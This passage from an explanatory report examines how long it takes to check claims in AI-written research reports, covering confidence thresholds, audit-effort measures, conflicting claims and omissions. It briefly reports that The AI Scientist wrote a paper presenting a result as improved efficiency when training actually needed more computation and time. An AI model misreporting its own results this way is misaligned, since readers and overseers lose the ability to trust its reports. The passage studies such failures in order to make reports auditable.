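- The second version also cited a passage and stated a confidence for each item, and declined to answer where the document gave no support.
- The third version then checked its own output against the source.

Ahuja modelled a reviewer who inspects every item below a confidence threshold, but nobody timed a real reviewer. Ahuja set the threshold on half the cases, so that uninspected errors would make up no more than 1% of all items, and then applied it to the other half.

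| Version | Share of items to inspect | Error limit held | Average machine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 set-ups | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| With self-checking | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The plain version gives the reviewer no confidence levels to sort by, so by definition it needs a full review. The fall to 49% therefore measures the value of the confidence levels. It isn't evidence that citations reduce checking, because the model sorts items by confidence alone and doesn't count how long each inspection takes.

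Checking 49% of the claims in the 200-claim report would mean checking 98 claims, which would take 54 minutes at 33 seconds each. The 1% limit would still allow two of the four errors to go uninspected. The model also counts every inspected error as caught. About 5.2% of the items in the second version were wrong. If errors amounting to 1% of all items go uninspected, and people miss 19% of the errors they do inspect, about 1.8% of all items would be undetected errors.

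The saving may not apply to research reports. Ahuja measured how well confidence separated right items from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.52 for summaries of long filings, the task most like writing a report. A reader who used confidence to choose which claims to check would do hardly better than one who checked a random sample. Four of the six tasks also used artificial documents that were tidier than real ones.

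### Measuring the effort of an audit

Developers could compare report-writing systems by how long their claims take to check. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose checking time as one of four measures of "claim-level auditability". The other three are the share of claims that a reader can trace to sources, the share of citations that support their claims, and the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.

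To measure audit effort, an expert checks a representative sample of *k* claims, with access to the cited sources and a map of how the system got from them to each claim. If the checks take *T*<sub>1</sub> to *T*<sub>*k*</sub> minutes, the audit effort is the average,

*A* = (*T*<sub>1</sub> + … + *T*<sub>*k*</sub>) / *k*.

This is the *t* in the basic formula, so a reader still has to multiply it by the number of claims to get the total checking time. A system could lower its average by adding trivial claims that take seconds to check, even though they would make the whole report slower to audit. The measure also doesn't show whether the expert's verdicts are right.

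Rasheed and colleagues define audit effort but report no measurements of it. They suggest estimating it automatically by counting the sources and reasoning steps behind each claim. This would take little effort, but a link to one sentence and a link to a 300-page document would each count as one source. Someone would first have to show that the count predicts real checking times.

They also propose that a report is auditable only if checking it takes much less effort than producing it. It is more useful to measure the effort of producing it by the time a person would need to do the research than by the agent's running time, because no human audit could be much faster than an agent that writes a report in minutes. By that measure, 17 minutes per claim could be acceptable for a report that replaces months of work.

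Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, points out that every reader pays the cost of checking again, while an author has to lay out the evidence only once. If preparation takes *P* minutes and saves each of *R* readers *g* minutes, it saves time overall when

*P* < *Rg*.

In the 200-claim example, retrieved paragraphs save each reader 43 minutes compared with PDFs. If someone spent eight hours preparing them by hand, it would take twelve readers to save more time than that. Most AI-written reports probably have fewer readers, so preparation has to be automatic or very quick.

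### Errors that no single claim contains

A report can mislead even if every claim in it is true and has a good citation, for example when two claims conflict. Suppose one section gives a city's population as 410,000, from a census, and a later section calculates crimes per resident using 460,000, from an estimate that includes the suburbs. Both numbers match their sources, and a reader who checks the claims one at a time may never notice that the numbers cover different areas.

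Looking for conflicts between claims takes more work than checking the claims themselves. A report with *n* claims has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 200 claims make 19,900 pairs. At one second per pair, comparing them would take about five and a half hours, and doubling the number of claims would roughly quadruple the time. Sorting the claims into twenty subject groups of ten would leave only 900 pairs to compare, but would miss any conflict between groups.

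A conclusion may also not follow from the claims before it. Rasheed and colleagues describe a paper by The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own experiments and writes them up. The system's task was to make neural network training more efficient by reducing computation while keeping accuracy. Accuracy rose, but training needed 23% more calculations and took 18% longer. The paper presented this as improved efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. Checking only the accuracy figures would have found nothing wrong. Evaluators spent hours reading the code and logs to work out what had happened.

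Readers have to search outside a report to find what it omits. If seven of ten trials found that a drug doesn't work, a report that describes only the other three can pass every claim check. How long it takes to find the missing seven depends on how much others have written about the subject, so checking a short report for omissions can take as long as checking a long one.

Sometimes the missing information is in the cited source itself. Fang and colleagues describe a short letter from 1980, which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. Other authors cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. By 2017, fewer than 20% of the citations had mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. Someone who followed a link to the letter would notice the problem by reading it closely, but not by just looking for matching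 words.

To check an agent's search results, a user may need to see how it searched. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. A link to the apartment it chose can confirm the price but can't show whether the agent missed a cheaper one. The paper's tool, also called HANSEL, reopens the pages the agent relied on with its search terms, filters and sort order in place, so a user can see, for example, that it searched the wrong area. In a study with 14 people, participants who completed their tasks correctly did so faster with the tool. Each task had a single answer, so the study doesn't show how well the tool would work for a long report.

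To measure omissions, researchers need a separate list of what a report should contain. *DRBench Pro* (2026) builds such lists from structured knowledge about each topic, then scores how broadly and deeply a report covers the topic. An ordinary reader has no such list, but comparing two reports on the same question can reveal some gaps. *CompareDR* describes two reports on Japan's market for elderly consumers. One estimates total demand in three scenarios and concludes that it could stay stable until 2050, and the other divides customers by age, income and living arrangements to find business opportunities. Checking every claim in either report would not show that it lacks the other's analysis.

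Better records could make some of these problems easier to find. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside a paper, a map of its claims, evidence and assumptions with links marked "supports" or "contradicts". A reader could then check only what the conclusion depends on, and the author would have to state how the evidence leads to it. Ma has built a prototype but hasn't tested whether it saves readers time. Readers would still have to search for sources that the author never found or chose to leave out, because the map wouldn't include them.
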